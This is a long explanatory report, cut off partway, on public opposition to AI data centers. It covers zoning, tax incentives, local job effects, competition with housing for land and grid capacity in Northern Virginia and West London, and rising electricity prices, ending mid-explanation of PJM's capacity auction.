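# Public hostility toward AI data centers and anger over housing and living costs

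## Until 2022: what data centers are and why towns wanted them

A data center is a building full of computer servers, and by late 2026 most Americans did not want one near their homes. The Data Center Tracker, a public database, logged more than 1,200 zoning fights, campaigns and moratoriums (temporary legal halts to new permits) between early 2024 and July 2026 (Yue and Zeng, *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, 2026). That July, New York's governor ordered a pause of up to a year on the largest new projects, the first statewide ban of its kind (Murph, *Data Center Boom*, 2026). Opponents complain about noise, water use and secrecy, and say the buildings raise the cost of living.

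Three questions need different evidence and can have different answers: whether data centers have raised living costs, whether people believe they have, and whether that belief is why people object. Before 2022, hardly anyone was asking these questions, and counties had reasons to compete for data centers.

### What is in the building, and who works there

A modern data center looks like a warehouse from the outside. It holds rows of servers, storage drives and network equipment. Industrial chillers cool the equipment, a substation draws power directly from high-voltage lines, and diesel generators the size of trailers provide backup power. The median site in Virginia has 35 of these generators. These details come from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) and probably the fullest public account of how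 the industry affects the places that host it. Virginia was the obvious state to produce such an account because its suburbs of Washington, D.C., hold 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity.

Some companies, such as banks, run data centers for themselves. Others rent out space to many tenants, an arrangement called colocation. The biggest, called hyperscale data centers, serve companies like Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. An AI data center trains or runs AI models, and it usually needs more power than an ordinary one because its graphics processors draw more than conventional chips. Models don't have to be trained near customers, so AI gave remote counties a chance to attract an industry that had mostly stayed near big cities.

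One of the smaller data centers built recently in Virginia can draw 18 megawatts (MW) of power, which JLARC equated with 4,500 homes. The largest new ones draw from 100 to over 200 MW each, and some planned campuses will need well over 1,000 MW (a gigawatt), more than the state's largest nuclear reactor produces. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* equates a single large facility with roughly 80,000 homes. These conversions are inexact. JLARC's 18 MW example works out to 250 homes per megawatt, while its figure for all of Virginia's data centers, 5,050 MW or 2 million households, works out to nearly 400. Whole towns may be a more reliable comparison. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW, so one large data center can draw as much as twenty such towns.

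Data centers employ few people once they are running. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 at some distribution centers. The jobs pay well, averaging about $100,000 a year. Construction employs far more people, around 1,500 on site at the peak, but a single building takes only 12 to 18 months to build. A large campus can take seven years.

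Press releases often promise much higher job numbers. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the standard method for producing them. An economist counts the direct jobs in building and running the facility, then adds indirect jobs at its suppliers and induced jobs in the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their wages. JLARC's consultants did this for Virginia and arrived at 74,000 jobs a year, of which 59,000 came from construction and 15,000 from operations. Only 4,400 of the operations jobs were held by people employed directly by data center companies. Including full-time contractors, JLARC estimated that a little over 8,000 people worked in the buildings. Counting indirect and induced jobs isn't dishonest, but the 59,000 jobs last only as long as construction continues. JLARC itself noted that the industry would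 have to keep growing to maintain the same level of benefit.

### What a household pays for in its electricity bill

A household's electricity bill covers energy, which is the cost of producing or buying each kilowatt-hour, and capacity, which is what power plants earn for being available when demand peaks. Virginia's utilities combine these into one generation charge. Transmission charges pay for the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and distribution charges pay for local substations and street wires. In 2023, a typical household customer of Dominion Energy, which serves most of Northern Virginia, paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission together.

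Mayors and county boards don't set electricity rates or the costs behind them. Virginia's State Corporation Commission approves what utilities may charge, and other states have similar commissions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves how transmission costs are split among utilities. Wholesale power prices are set in markets, which in Virginia are run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. Few people outside the industry followed PJM's capacity auctions before 2024.

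Regulators sort customers into classes (households, small businesses, large industrial users) and try to charge each class roughly what it costs to serve. Consultants hired by JLARC found that data centers were paying their share under the rates then in force. A data center normally has its own substation, which Dominion requires the customer to pay for by contract, so little of that cost reaches other customers' distribution charges. The costs of power plants and transmission lines are harder to assign because all customers share them. If a few very large customers make new ones necessary, customers in every class, including households, will cover part of the fixed cost for decades.

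For a long time this worry was theoretical. Virginia's electricity demand was flat from 2006 to 2020 because efficiency gains offset population growth, and large new customers had arrived slowly enough for the existing grid to absorb them. A county official who welcomed a data center in 2012 had no particular reason to think about anyone's power bill.

### Who can say no

Local governments can approve or reject a data center, and almost no one else can. In *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026), Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, says a locality ends up judging a data center the way it would judge a Walmart.

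The county or town first writes a comprehensive plan, which describes where growth should go but isn't legally binding. It then adopts a zoning ordinance, a binding law that divides the land into zones and lists what an owner may build in each.

If a zoning ordinance lists data centers as a by-right use in a zone, the developer needs only an administrative permit. County staff check the drawings against the rules, and there is no hearing. The county cannot ask for anything the ordinance doesn't already require, such as a few extra feet between the building and its neighbors. Some ordinances require a special permit. The elected council or board of supervisors normally decides whether to grant it, often after a public hearing, and can attach conditions such as a lower roof. If the ordinance prohibits data centers in the zone, the developer can apply for a rezoning, which changes the uses allowed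 on the land. That requires a public hearing and a vote of the elected officials. Planning commissions and professional staff give advice, but the officials don't have to follow it. In Loudoun County, Virginia, the board approved the True North project even though its staff had recommended denial on the grounds that the county's plan did not support data centers on that land.

Permission is also hard to take back. When Loudoun's board ended by-right data centers in March 2025, some projects already in the pipeline kept their old rights and would lose them only if the developer substantively changed the plans, Murph reported. So a rule that a county adopts can determine what is built beside a subdivision two decades later.

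### Taxes in exchange for land and power

The county benefited mostly from tax revenue. It taxes a data center's land and building, as it does with a house. In Virginia it also taxes business equipment, and a data center is full of expensive equipment that the owner replaces about every five years, which resets the taxable value each time. The county has to provide very little in return, because fifty employees add few children to the schools and little traffic to the roads. Local officials told JLARC that this was a large part of the attraction.

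Loudoun is the extreme case. In fiscal year 2023 data centers supplied 31 percent of its local tax revenue, compared with 7 percent in neighboring Prince William County, whose market was a third the size. Murph gives a projection of $1.3 billion in data center tax revenue for Loudoun in fiscal 2027 and says data centers now bring in almost half of the county's property tax. That share can't be compared with JLARC's 31 percent to show a trend, because property tax is a narrower base. Michael Turner, the vice chair of Loudoun's board, recalled telling callers who found data centers ugly that their taxes were about 25 percent lower than anywhere else in the Washington area. Data centers probably did lower taxes, though Turner, a politician answering annoyed constituents, credited them with the whole difference between Loudoun and its neighbors. Staff in Loudoun and Prince William told JLARC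 that the money had allowed their counties to lower real estate tax rates. Henrico County put some of its revenue into an affordable housing fund, and Mecklenburg County built schools.

Counties that wanted data centers had to compete for them by offering tax abatements. JLARC estimated that a data center with $150 million of computer equipment would pay between $0.4 million and $10.8 million in local taxes over five years, depending on the Virginia locality. Five localities around Fredericksburg set a common tax rate of $1.25 per $100 of equipment value, the Fredericksburg Free Press reported, presumably to stop undercutting one another.

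States also competed for data centers. By 2024, 34 of them exempted data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's statewide exemption began in 2010 and saved the industry $928 million in fiscal 2023. Most of that came out of the state's share of the tax, while the counties collected the property tax revenue, so the deal looked cheaper to county officials than to state officials.

The best estimate of what the tax breaks cost a state comes from Georgia. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) puts the state tax forgone under Georgia's 2018 exemption at $474 million in 2025, $625 million in 2026 and $867 million by 2030. The exemption generated about $42 million in new tax revenue in 2025. Such estimates depend on how many data centers would have come without the tax break. A 2022 evaluation had almost no Georgia data, so it used an assumption from Virginia that the exemption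 was responsible for 90 percent of construction. Justice and Shepherd had records on 34 data centers and a national database for comparison, and they estimated 30 percent. By that estimate, the other 70 percent would have been built anyway, and Georgia was forgoing the tax on those as well.

Even after that correction, their report estimates that the exemption generates $2.86 of economic output for every dollar of tax forgone, against $1.32 if the state had collected the money and spent it on public services. But that output is mostly wages and profits, and little of it comes back to the treasury. In 2022 Georgia's legislature also reduced what it asked for in return, cutting the number of jobs a data center had to create in the smallest counties from 20 to five.

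### The growth machine

The sociologist Harvey Molotch offered an explanation for deals like these in his 1976 article "The City as a Growth Machine". He argued that the influential people in an American town may disagree about nearly everything else but agree on growth, because their wealth depends on land. Landowners and developers gain directly when land is used more intensively, while banks, utilities and the local newspaper gain from a bigger market. They have the most reason to take an interest in local government, so it spends much of its effort competing with other towns for investment.

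On this account, they present growth to everyone else as a source of jobs. Molotch thought that claim was mostly wrong. A company that picks one town over another moves jobs around the country without adding to the total. Newcomers take many of the new jobs, so unemployment among existing residents hardly falls, while those residents still get the traffic and pollution.

According to Mathur and Sharma, Susan Bourgeois had been head of Louisiana's economic development agency for 15 minutes in 2024 when the chief executive of the local electric utility took her aside in a hotel lobby to talk about a project for Meta, one of the largest AI data centers in the world.

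Molotch's account of jobs fits data centers less well. In his account, growth brings more people to a town. An employer brings workers, the workers need houses and shops, and land values rise all over town. A data center with 50 employees brings hardly any of that. The landowner who sells the site and the treasury both gain, but shopkeepers may not notice any difference. Chris Clark, who runs the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, told Mathur and Sharma that this was an advantage for rural places, since a data center puts no stress on housing or schools. His argument is respectable, but it rests on tax revenue, so every tax abatement weakens it.

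Politicians went on promising jobs anyway. Michigan passed tax exemptions in 2015 to attract Switch, a company that said its data center near Grand Rapids would create 1,000 jobs. The law required 400 by 2022. According to *Michigan Offers Handouts for Data Centers Promising Jobs. Will Those Jobs Come?* (Kim and Anwar, 2025), Switch reported 26, and the state kept the exemption and later widened it. Kim and Anwar write as critics of the industry, and Michigan never audited the job numbers, so the true count could be higher, though it would have to be about 15 times higher to reach 400.

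### Did the places that said yes gain?

The most direct test comes from Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, business researchers at Georgia Tech. They compared how each county's economy changed after its first data center began operating with how the economies of similar counties without data centers changed over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between them is the effect of the data center.

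In the first three years the gap was small, with employment up about 0.9 percent, wages 1.1 percent and the number of businesses 1 percent. Over the longer run, the increases grew to roughly 3.5 percent for employment, 5 percent for wages and 4.7 percent for the number of businesses. Household income rose by 1.9 percent and building permits by 16.1 percent.

The gains were concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by about 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. In less populous counties, which most needed a new employer, the effect on both was negligible. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to what each local economy could already supply. A data center needs contractors, equipment suppliers, engineers and professional services, which a well-off metropolitan county already has. A rural county has to bring them in from outside, and the money spent on them leaves the county.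 According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, rural counties did see a small fall in unemployment, and they gained whatever tax they managed to collect.

A 3.5 percent increase would mean 3,500 more jobs in a county with 100,000, which is a lot to attribute to a building with a staff of 50. Part of the explanation is that many counties went on to attract several data centers, and Yue and Zeng found larger gains where that happened within five years. The estimate may also include growth that was already under way. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright point out that counties with data centers were growing faster than others before the data centers came. They therefore compared places that got a data center with places where a company had announced one and then canceled it. Over ten years, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing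 and 43 percent in telecommunications. Because these are small industries, the increase came to between 100 and 200 jobs in a typical county, and wages did not change.

The two job figures measure slightly different things, because Bahar and Wright found large increases in the industries closest to data centers, while Yue and Zeng counted every job in the county. Their findings on wages conflict. Neither result looks final, and Bahar and Wright have already revised their figures once after enlarging their sample. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) used a third method and also found lasting gains in employment and the number of businesses, along with higher prices for houses and electricity. Some local job gain is therefore likely, but in a rural county with a single data center it is probably close to the number of people who work in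 the building.

### Northern Virginia from 2000 to 2022

Loudoun's data centers go back to 1992, when a group of network companies set up one of the first internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to each other, in an office building in neighboring Fairfax County. America Online and others followed and laid fiber-optic cable in Loudoun, which was still mostly farms and woods. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator decided that a data center counted as an office building. That was reasonable at the time. JLARC notes that even in the mid-2010s, data centers were much smaller and resembled ordinary commercial offices. The decision meant that a company could build a data center by right wherever the county allowed offices.

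In 2014 the board wrote data centers into the zoning ordinance as a by-right use in five districts and set some design standards. Residents had raised concerns at a public session about noise and the distance between the buildings and their homes. The board did not pass the provisions that would have required significant noise testing and large setbacks.

As industrial land began to run out around 2015 and land prices rose, companies bought parcels in office parks, which Loudoun had intended to sit among houses. Turner told Murph that "we did not realize at the time" that the buyers were acquiring sites where they could build by right. Between 2003 and 2023, as the industry grew there, the county made amendments like the one in 2014 but did not overhaul its zoning ordinance to match a new comprehensive plan.

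The first noise complaints came from a few neighborhoods. Residents of Brook Haven, in Loudoun, contacted the county in 2021, and those of Great Oak, in Prince William, called the county police in May 2022. They described a constant hum, like an industrial-scale air conditioner, that some of them could hear indoors. Some people living near noisy sites told JLARC about migraines and lost sleep. The sound measured 40 to 59 decibels at the sites JLARC reviewed, which is usually within the limits in the counties' noise ordinances. Those ordinances were written for barking dogs and loud parties, and the maximum fine was $500. An operator who stayed under the limit did not have to reduce the noise. Brook Haven residents waited until November 2023 for an attempted fix, and some people in Great Oak were still not satisfied by October 2024.

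JLARC counted at least 15 sites with noise problems, about a tenth of those operating in Virginia. Almost nobody it interviewed, including representatives of neighborhoods that were fighting data centers, had seen home values fall. Buyers had few alternatives in such a tight housing market. But 29 percent of data center properties stood within 200 feet of residential land, and according to Turner, companies began using their by-right options in 2022 on parcels they had bought years before. Neighbors discovered that the county had long ago allowed data centers on that land and that there would be no hearing.

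Even where there was a hearing, people felt misled. Early in 2022 a company called Vantage applied to build a 354,502-square-foot data center in Sterling, in eastern Loudoun. A few months later it asked for 803,085 square feet, and got it. That October, Vantage invited the neighbors to a local brewery to hear about the project. Greg Pirio, who lives 200 yards from the site, says nobody mentioned a power plant. The data center now runs on eight gas turbines of its own, which Vantage calls a temporary measure until the grid can supply enough power.

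## From 2022: data centers compete with housing for land and power

The first Virginians to complain about data centers were homeowners who wanted less noise, but home builders were concerned about competition for land. Around 2021, Steve Alloy, who runs the builder Stanley Martin, was preparing to build 516 homes in Prince William County when he noticed that companies such as Microsoft and Google were buying much of the land around the site (Parker, 2026, *Land Grab for Data Centers Is One More Obstacle to Much-Needed Housing*).

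A data center can make housing scarcer by taking land, by using up the local grid's capacity, or by hiring away the people who build houses. It can also raise or lower the price of nearby homes.

### Land

To work out the most they can pay for land, home builders start with the price at which the finished homes will sell and subtract construction, roads, pipes, financing and profit. Land is a small part of the cost of a data center, so a data center company can bid much more. When the two compete for the same parcel, the result is usually no homes there rather than more expensive ones. Home prices elsewhere rise only if builders can't find other land nearby or can't get permission to put more homes on the land they have.

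In the broadest measure of this competition, JLARC estimated that data centers took up 20 to 30 percent of the land developed in Loudoun and Prince William between 2013 and 2021. By late 2024, data center development there had grown by another 50 percent. JLARC reasoned that in such fast-growing counties some of this land would otherwise have gone to housing, shops or distribution centers, but it did not estimate how much. Some of the land was in industrial zones, where building houses would have required rezoning. Statewide the footprint is small, with Virginia's operating data centers covering an area equal to about 1.4 percent of the farmland the state lost between 2017 and 2022.

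Most of the very high land prices cited in this debate appear in *Servers Over Shelter*, an article by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB). In November 2025, SDC Capital Partners paid $615 million for 97 acres in Loudoun, about $6.3 million an acre. NAHB compared such sales with median land prices of about $125,000 an acre in Loudoun and $93,750 in Prince William, and concluded that data center bidders will pay 30 to 50 times what developers are used to paying.

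That multiple is misleading. A countywide median covers all kinds of land, including fields with no sewer, no nearby substation and little permission to build, so it isn't the price a builder pays for subdivision land. NAHB uses its medians but concedes that they are "not perfect comparisons to fully entitled development sites", meaning sites that already have their permissions. Pro Builder's *How Data Centers Are Impacting Housing Supply*, a trade magazine article, repeated the medians without the caveat.

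The earlier price of the same land is a better comparison. According to the real estate news site Inman, the seller had assembled the 97 acres, largely in 2021, for about $57 million, or roughly $590,000 an acre. That was already almost five times the county median. The price then rose nearly elevenfold in about four years. Part of the increase may reflect the work of combining parcels and securing approvals, but data center demand probably explains most of it.

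NAHB also has a stake in the issue, because its members buy land and want it cheaper. It complains in its article that Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax but gives builders no comparable help. The sale prices are probably right, but inferences from them need more care.

Dividing each price by a number of homes allows a comparison with the median home sale price, which was $750,000 in Northern Virginia in 2025. NAHB mentions no housing plan for the 97 acres, so the first two rows below assume four detached houses an acre.

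| Site | Price of the land | Homes | Land cost per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 acres in Loudoun, as assembled largely in 2021 | about $57 million | 388 (assumed) | $147,000 |
| The same 97 acres in 2025 | $615 million | 388 (assumed) | $1.59 million |
| Village Place, Northern Virginia | $31 million | 250 (building rights) | $124,000 |
| Plum Farms, Hoffman Estates, Illinois | $45 million | 1,000 to 1,350 (proposed) | $33,000 to $45,000 |
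| Roppolo subdivision, Elk Grove Village, Illinois | about $52 million | 55 (existing) | $950,000 |

Nobody could build an ordinary subdivision on land that costs $1.59 million per house. At 12 townhouses an acre, the land would cost about $530,000 per home, which is still far too much. At 60 apartments an acre, it would cost about $106,000 per home, which might be workable if the county allowed that density.

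The two cheaper sales are better evidence of lost housing than the record one, because someone had planned homes on the land. The economics blog The Dangerous Economist (2026) excerpts a Wall Street Journal report on Village Place, a housing development with the rights to build another 250 units. Its owner sold the land to a data center developer for $31 million. In Hoffman Estates, outside Chicago, a data center venture bought more than 180 acres and ended a plan for at least 1,000 homes, an ice rink and walking trails, according to The Real Deal's *Karis Critical buys Plum Farms site in Hoffman Estates* (2025). A builder could plausibly have bid these prices per home, so the data center developers may have won by fairly modest margins. But planned homes don't always get built. The Plum Farms owner's family had held the land for decades, and the proposal might have gone unbuilt for another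 decade.

Some home builders also sell land for data centers or propose to develop data centers themselves. The home builder Stanley Martin bought land for just over $50 million, and Amazon later agreed to pay it $700 million for part of that land, according to the same Journal excerpts. This is probably the land where Alloy planned the 516 homes, in which case Amazon's price comes to about $1.36 million for each home given up. Natelli Communities, a family firm that has worked on planned communities for more than 40 years, has proposed data center campuses in North Carolina and Maryland, Inman reported.

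In Elk Grove Village, Stream Data Centers bought and razed 55 homes to make way for a data center campus, according to NAHB. The company had offered owners in the Roppolo subdivision about $950,000 each, according to The Real Deal's *Elk Grove homeowners cash in from Stream Data Centers' land grab* (2023). The village board rezoned the land for industry and raised the height limit from 60 to 120 feet. The campus would cover 2 million square feet and could take a decade to finish, the Daily Herald reported.

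These 55 homes beside O'Hare airport were at risk from any industry that wanted the location, not only from AI data centers. The subdivision already had industry on several sides, and a developer had tried to build a trucking warehouse there three years earlier. Nearly two dozen owners agreed to sell to that developer, according to the Daily Herald's *Nearly two dozen willing to sell homes to make way for warehouse*. The plan got tied up in litigation and the builder backed out, the paper reported in *Data centers the latest proposal for Elk Grove Twp. subdivision*. In nearby Bensenville, developers cleared 106 houses for warehouses and other industrial buildings, and one two-story brick house sold for $1.7 million, the Daily Herald also reported. Unlike the warehouse developer, Stream offered enough money to persuade almost all the subdivision's owners at once.

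In Ashburn, in Loudoun County, a developer proposed buying the 143 homes in the Regency subdivision for about $576 million, or $4 million a home. The proposal required every owner to agree and reportedly stalled. The head of the homeowners' association told reporters that there was no formal offer.

In these cases, data centers displaced some planned homes and a few existing ones. It is unclear how much housing a region lost overall, since a builder who loses one site may build on another. The Georgia Tech study of counties found that building permits rose on average after a first data center opened, which is some evidence against the idea that data centers generally crowd out construction. They could still have done so in a few counties with very little spare land, most likely Loudoun and Prince William.

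### Grid connections in West London

In the West London boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow, new apartment blocks with land, money and planning permission stood empty, or nearly did, for lack of electricity.

Data center operators wanted sites there because fiber-optic cables run along the M4 motorway toward the Atlantic. Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN), which owns the local wires, gave out capacity on a first-come, first-served basis, as its license required. An applicant who accepted a quote held a claim on future capacity. A housing developer who applied later had to wait until SSEN and National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network, had built more capacity.

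In July 2022 the Greater London Authority (GLA), the city's government, told developers that the spare electrical capacity had run out. According to the GLA's *West London Electrical Capacity Constraints* (2022), data centers had taken what was left in SSEN's West London region for the rest of the decade. New applicants needing more than about 1 MVA (roughly a megawatt) were receiving connection dates as late as 2035, though schemes of fewer than 25 homes could still go ahead. Of the nine local substations the GLA listed under Ealing, four had already carried peak loads above their safe rating, one of them by 18 percent.

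Most of London's new homes come in schemes larger than 25 units, so the exemption gave limited relief. The property consultancy Montagu Evans' *Gridlock* put the three boroughs' output at over 4,000 homes in 2021, about 11 percent of London's supply, and cited a 575-home scheme in Southall that had full planning permission but couldn't secure power. By November 2022, 19 developments with around 5,300 homes were waiting, according to UK Property Forums' *GLA highlights the West London infrastructure squeeze*. That was more than the three boroughs built in a year, but only about a seventh of what London built. A June 2023 draft of the *West London Local Area Energy Plan* reported that some developments had received a connection date of 2037.

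The homes were not delayed until 2037. SSEN and National Grid let developments take their power in yearly steps as residents moved in, an arrangement called ramping. SSEN also tried to pay existing customers and battery owners to relieve the network at busy times. It sought 81 MW in one bidding round and 160 MW in another, but got less both times. It then reviewed its existing commitments and found that some customers had reserved power for buildings that never filled up or investments that never happened. SSEN was able to offer capacity or earlier connection dates to all 34 developers on a list the GLA had drawn up.

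By February 2025 this work had freed stalled sites with permission for 11,690 homes, and there was a way to proceed with 16,944 homes in the affected boroughs, according to the GLA's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025). The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, later wrote that over 12,000 homes "were connected". The GLA's term was "unlocked", meaning that a site had secured its connection, so some of those homes may not have been built yet. The high-voltage upgrades were still due to be completed in 2037.

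The Assembly's planning committee investigated the data centers' role in this and published its report, *Gridlocked*, in December 2025. The announcement, the London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025), describes growing electricity demand, including from data centers, as "a key factor" in housing delays but gives no percentage. The London Assembly's *Call for Evidence* (2025), which opened the inquiry, was blunter, attributing the constraints "in large part" to data centers. It put their demand at 273 MW in 2023, or 18 percent of West London's total, which looks too small to support that claim.

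The GLA had given a much larger share in 2022, when it said that demand from data centers equaled that of all other users combined, according to Data Center Dynamics' *GLA wants to change applications process to ease West London power crisis*. The two figures can probably both be right if the larger one counts power that data centers had requested and the smaller one counts power they were using. That would also explain why SSEN could free so much capacity by checking whether users needed the power they had reserved, although not all the idle reservations belonged to data centers.

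The industry rejects the blame. A representative told reporters in 2022 that successive governments had underinvested in the grid. E&T's *West London homebuilding on pause as electricity grid hits capacity* reported that the network companies' association named batteries alongside data centers. The area had also added 20,000 homes between 2017 and 2022, along with electric car chargers and electric heating. Data centers were probably the largest single cause of the shortage, but their demand delayed housing because the queue reserved power for whoever asked first, with few checks. There is good evidence of the delay, but none that it raised rents or house prices in London.

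The case also doesn't fully apply to Virginia. JLARC described delaying new large customers, such as data centers, as one of the main ways a utility there can protect the grid if construction falls behind. A new subdivision wouldn't have to wait behind a delayed data center for power.

Grid connections in London are still slow. Buro Happold's *London's Data Centre Future Growth Forecasts and Strategic Insights* (2025), a study for the GLA, counted 99 operating data centers and said new ones might wait 7 to 13 years to connect. It described a national reform that replaces the first-come, first-served queue with one that prioritizes projects that are ready and needed. In August 2026 Hounslow's councillors approved another data center, near Heathrow, that needs an 80 MVA connection. Koopman (2026), in *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*, reported that Ofgem, the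 energy regulator, was consulting on a fee to deter speculative applications.

Whether the new rules help housing depends on which projects count as needed. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), notes that the government now offers quicker grid connections to "strategic" data centers that meet its voluntary tests. That could remove speculative projects from the queue but still leave a housing scheme waiting behind a very large, genuine data center.

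### Electricians

Data centers and houses need some of the same construction workers, especially electricians. In Virginia, about 1,500 people work on a data center site at the peak of construction. The electricians' union estimates that electrical subcontractors account for 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction budget.

The best-known example is Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners are building the Stargate data center. Inman, drawing on the Texas Tribune, reported that electricians on the site earned twice as much as residential subcontractors. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, said homes were taking two months longer to finish. He said his electrician had lost "two of his lead men" and several helpers.

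This account is believable, but it comes from one builder in a small city with an exceptionally large project. The builder describes a delay but gives no price. A longer build adds interest on the builder's loan, and higher wages raise the cost of electrical work, but neither necessarily doubles the cost of a house. The pressure should also ease when construction ends, unless another campus follows.

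Inman pairs the Abilene story with Federal Reserve figures showing that investment in computers and related equipment rose from roughly $150 billion to nearly $400 billion in under two years, while investment in single-family homes stayed around $400 billion. The comparison shows little about labor, because most of the computer investment buys machines, and home building can stay flat for other reasons, including high mortgage rates.

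### Prices of homes near data centers

Homeowners and home buyers can have opposite worries about data centers. An owner may fear that noise from a nearby data center will lower the value of the house. A buyer would welcome the lower price, but would lose out if data centers raised prices by making the area more desirable or each lot valuable as a future server site.

Terry Clower and Keith Waters of George Mason University mapped Northern Virginia's data centers and compared their locations with 2023 home sales. Homes closer to a data center tended to sell for more, and the pattern held for detached houses, townhouses and condominiums, according to *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center*, a summary of the study from the university's Schar School.

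According to the researchers, data centers go where there are good roads, reliable utilities, jobs and an airport, and home buyers like most of those things too. Waters added that reasonably good planning may have helped, and that many data centers stand in places most people don't know about. The study compares different houses in a single year, so it doesn't prove that data centers raise home values. A house near Dulles Airport could sell for more than one farther out even if the data center down the road had taken $20,000 off its price, and the study couldn't detect that loss.

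Separating the two would take a before-and-after comparison like the Georgia Tech one, but using sales of similar houses instead of whole counties. It would also need to measure distance more finely, because the effect on a house 200 feet from the chillers may be very different from the effect on one two miles away. For now, the George Mason result and JLARC's interviews, which found almost nobody who had seen values fall, are decent evidence against a general collapse in home values around Northern Virginia's data centers. The George Mason result is little help in judging values on the few streets nearest the noise. In their national study, Alvarez and colleagues did find higher house prices where data centers arrived, which would benefit owners but indirectly raise costs for everyone trying to buy.

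### Who connects data centers with housing costs

Residents themselves rarely seem to connect data centers with housing. One of the few examples is in Elk Grove Village, where people at a May 2026 town hall worried about losing existing housing, according to Hoodline's *Elk Grove Mayor Claps Back at Critics Over Data Center Boom* (2026). The connection was easy to make there because residents had watched a company demolish a subdivision. Even so, the residents quoted talked about noise, traffic and the loss of homes, but not house prices.

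Elsewhere, opponents have raised other complaints. A September policy brief from George Mason University (2026) says opponents in Virginia cite electricity bills and water use. The headline of TechRadar's *‘This is rural. This is country. Leave it as it is’* suggests that people fighting a 600 MW project in protected countryside on the edge of London objected to losing that countryside. In 2022, *Possible west London ban on new homes*, by the residents' group West Ealing Neighbours, did repeat the warning about new homes, but the warning came from newspapers and the GLA.

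No prominent poll appears to have asked whether data centers make housing more expensive. The closest is a survey commissioned by the real estate company Redfin, in which nearly half of Americans opposed an AI data center in their neighborhood, Inman reported. Data centers were the development people least wanted next door, narrowly ahead of apartments. People angry mainly about scarce housing would presumably be more open to apartments.

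The housing argument comes mainly from builders, officials and writers. At a state hearing in January 2026, Andrew Clark, a lobbyist for Virginia's home builders, said that data centers were "outbidding residential developers" in much of Northern Virginia. The London Assembly made a similar argument about the electricity grid. An article in the Big Issue, a magazine that campaigns against poverty, called London's data centers bad news for the housing crisis (Elton 2026, *London data centres use 750,000 homes' worth of electricity*). Elton converts electricity use into homes at about one kilowatt per home, which gives nearly four times as many homes per megawatt as JLARC's Virginia example.

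The argument that data centers compete with housing can be right even if few residents make it, and it was largely right in West London. But it is weak evidence about why people turn up to oppose a project. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), which has reason to look for allies, knew of no reported case in which a home builder had sued a data center company over land. The lawsuits it knew of came mostly from residents, preservation groups and community organizations, and concerned approvals, siting, noise, the environment and closeness to homes and historic places.

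## 2024 and 2025: electricity bills become a political issue

The average price American households pay for electricity rose by 33 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by Utility Dive (2026). Most of that increase was ordinary inflation. For all customers, including shops and factories, the average price rose by almost 29 percent according to the research firm Rhodium Group, and by 3 percent after inflation according to the laboratory. Those two figures imply that prices in general rose by about 25 percent, so electricity became about 6 percent more expensive for households after inflation.

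That is a small rise to start a political fight, but people were used to stable prices. The average had risen only 8 percent in total between 2010 and 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Retail electricity prices have outpaced inflation since 2022, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electricity prices continue steady increase* (2025). Household prices also rose faster than prices for commercial customers, a group that includes most data centers. Commercial prices were 26 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019.

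Changes in electricity prices varied widely between states. Utility Dive reported that electricity got cheaper after inflation in 29 states between 2019 and 2025, while California, the Northeast and parts of the Mid-Atlantic had larger increases. EUCI's *Electric prices jump 9% year over year* used federal data to compare February 2026 with February 2025 and found the biggest increases in Virginia (26.3 percent) and Ohio (21.9 percent), both of which have had data center booms. This suggests that data centers may have contributed, but it compares only two months, and a severe winter storm had just pushed up the cost of power.

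Data centers can't explain much of the national rise in bills. Total electricity use grew by only about 6 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to figures in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, and data centers account for only part of that. *What's behind your eye-popping power bill?* (Sadasivam and Aldern, 2026), a region-by-region analysis for the environmental news site Grist, concluded that the cause was "probably not data centers (yet)". Economists have since tested this with better methods. In 2024 and 2025, the strongest case for blaming data centers came from PJM's capacity auction.

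### How the auction works

PJM holds the auction to make sure enough power plants will be available in a future "delivery year", which runs from June to May. It first forecasts peak demand for that year, using what local utilities tell it about the data centers they expect. It then adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. Finally, PJM draws up a demand curve, a schedule of what it will pay for each quantity of capacity. The price is high when supply is below the target and drops quickly once supply exceeds it.

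Next, power plant owners offer their capacity and name the lowest price they would take. PJM discounts each plant's capacity for the chance that it won't be running when the grid needs it most, so 100 MW of solar panels counts for much less than 100 MW. Large customers can also offer to cut their use at peak times.

PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted plant receives the price at that point, called the clearing price. A nuclear plant whose owner would have accepted $20 gets $270 if the auction clears at $270. PJM then charges utilities and other electricity suppliers based on how much their customers use at peak times. These companies recover the money through the generation part of customers' bills.

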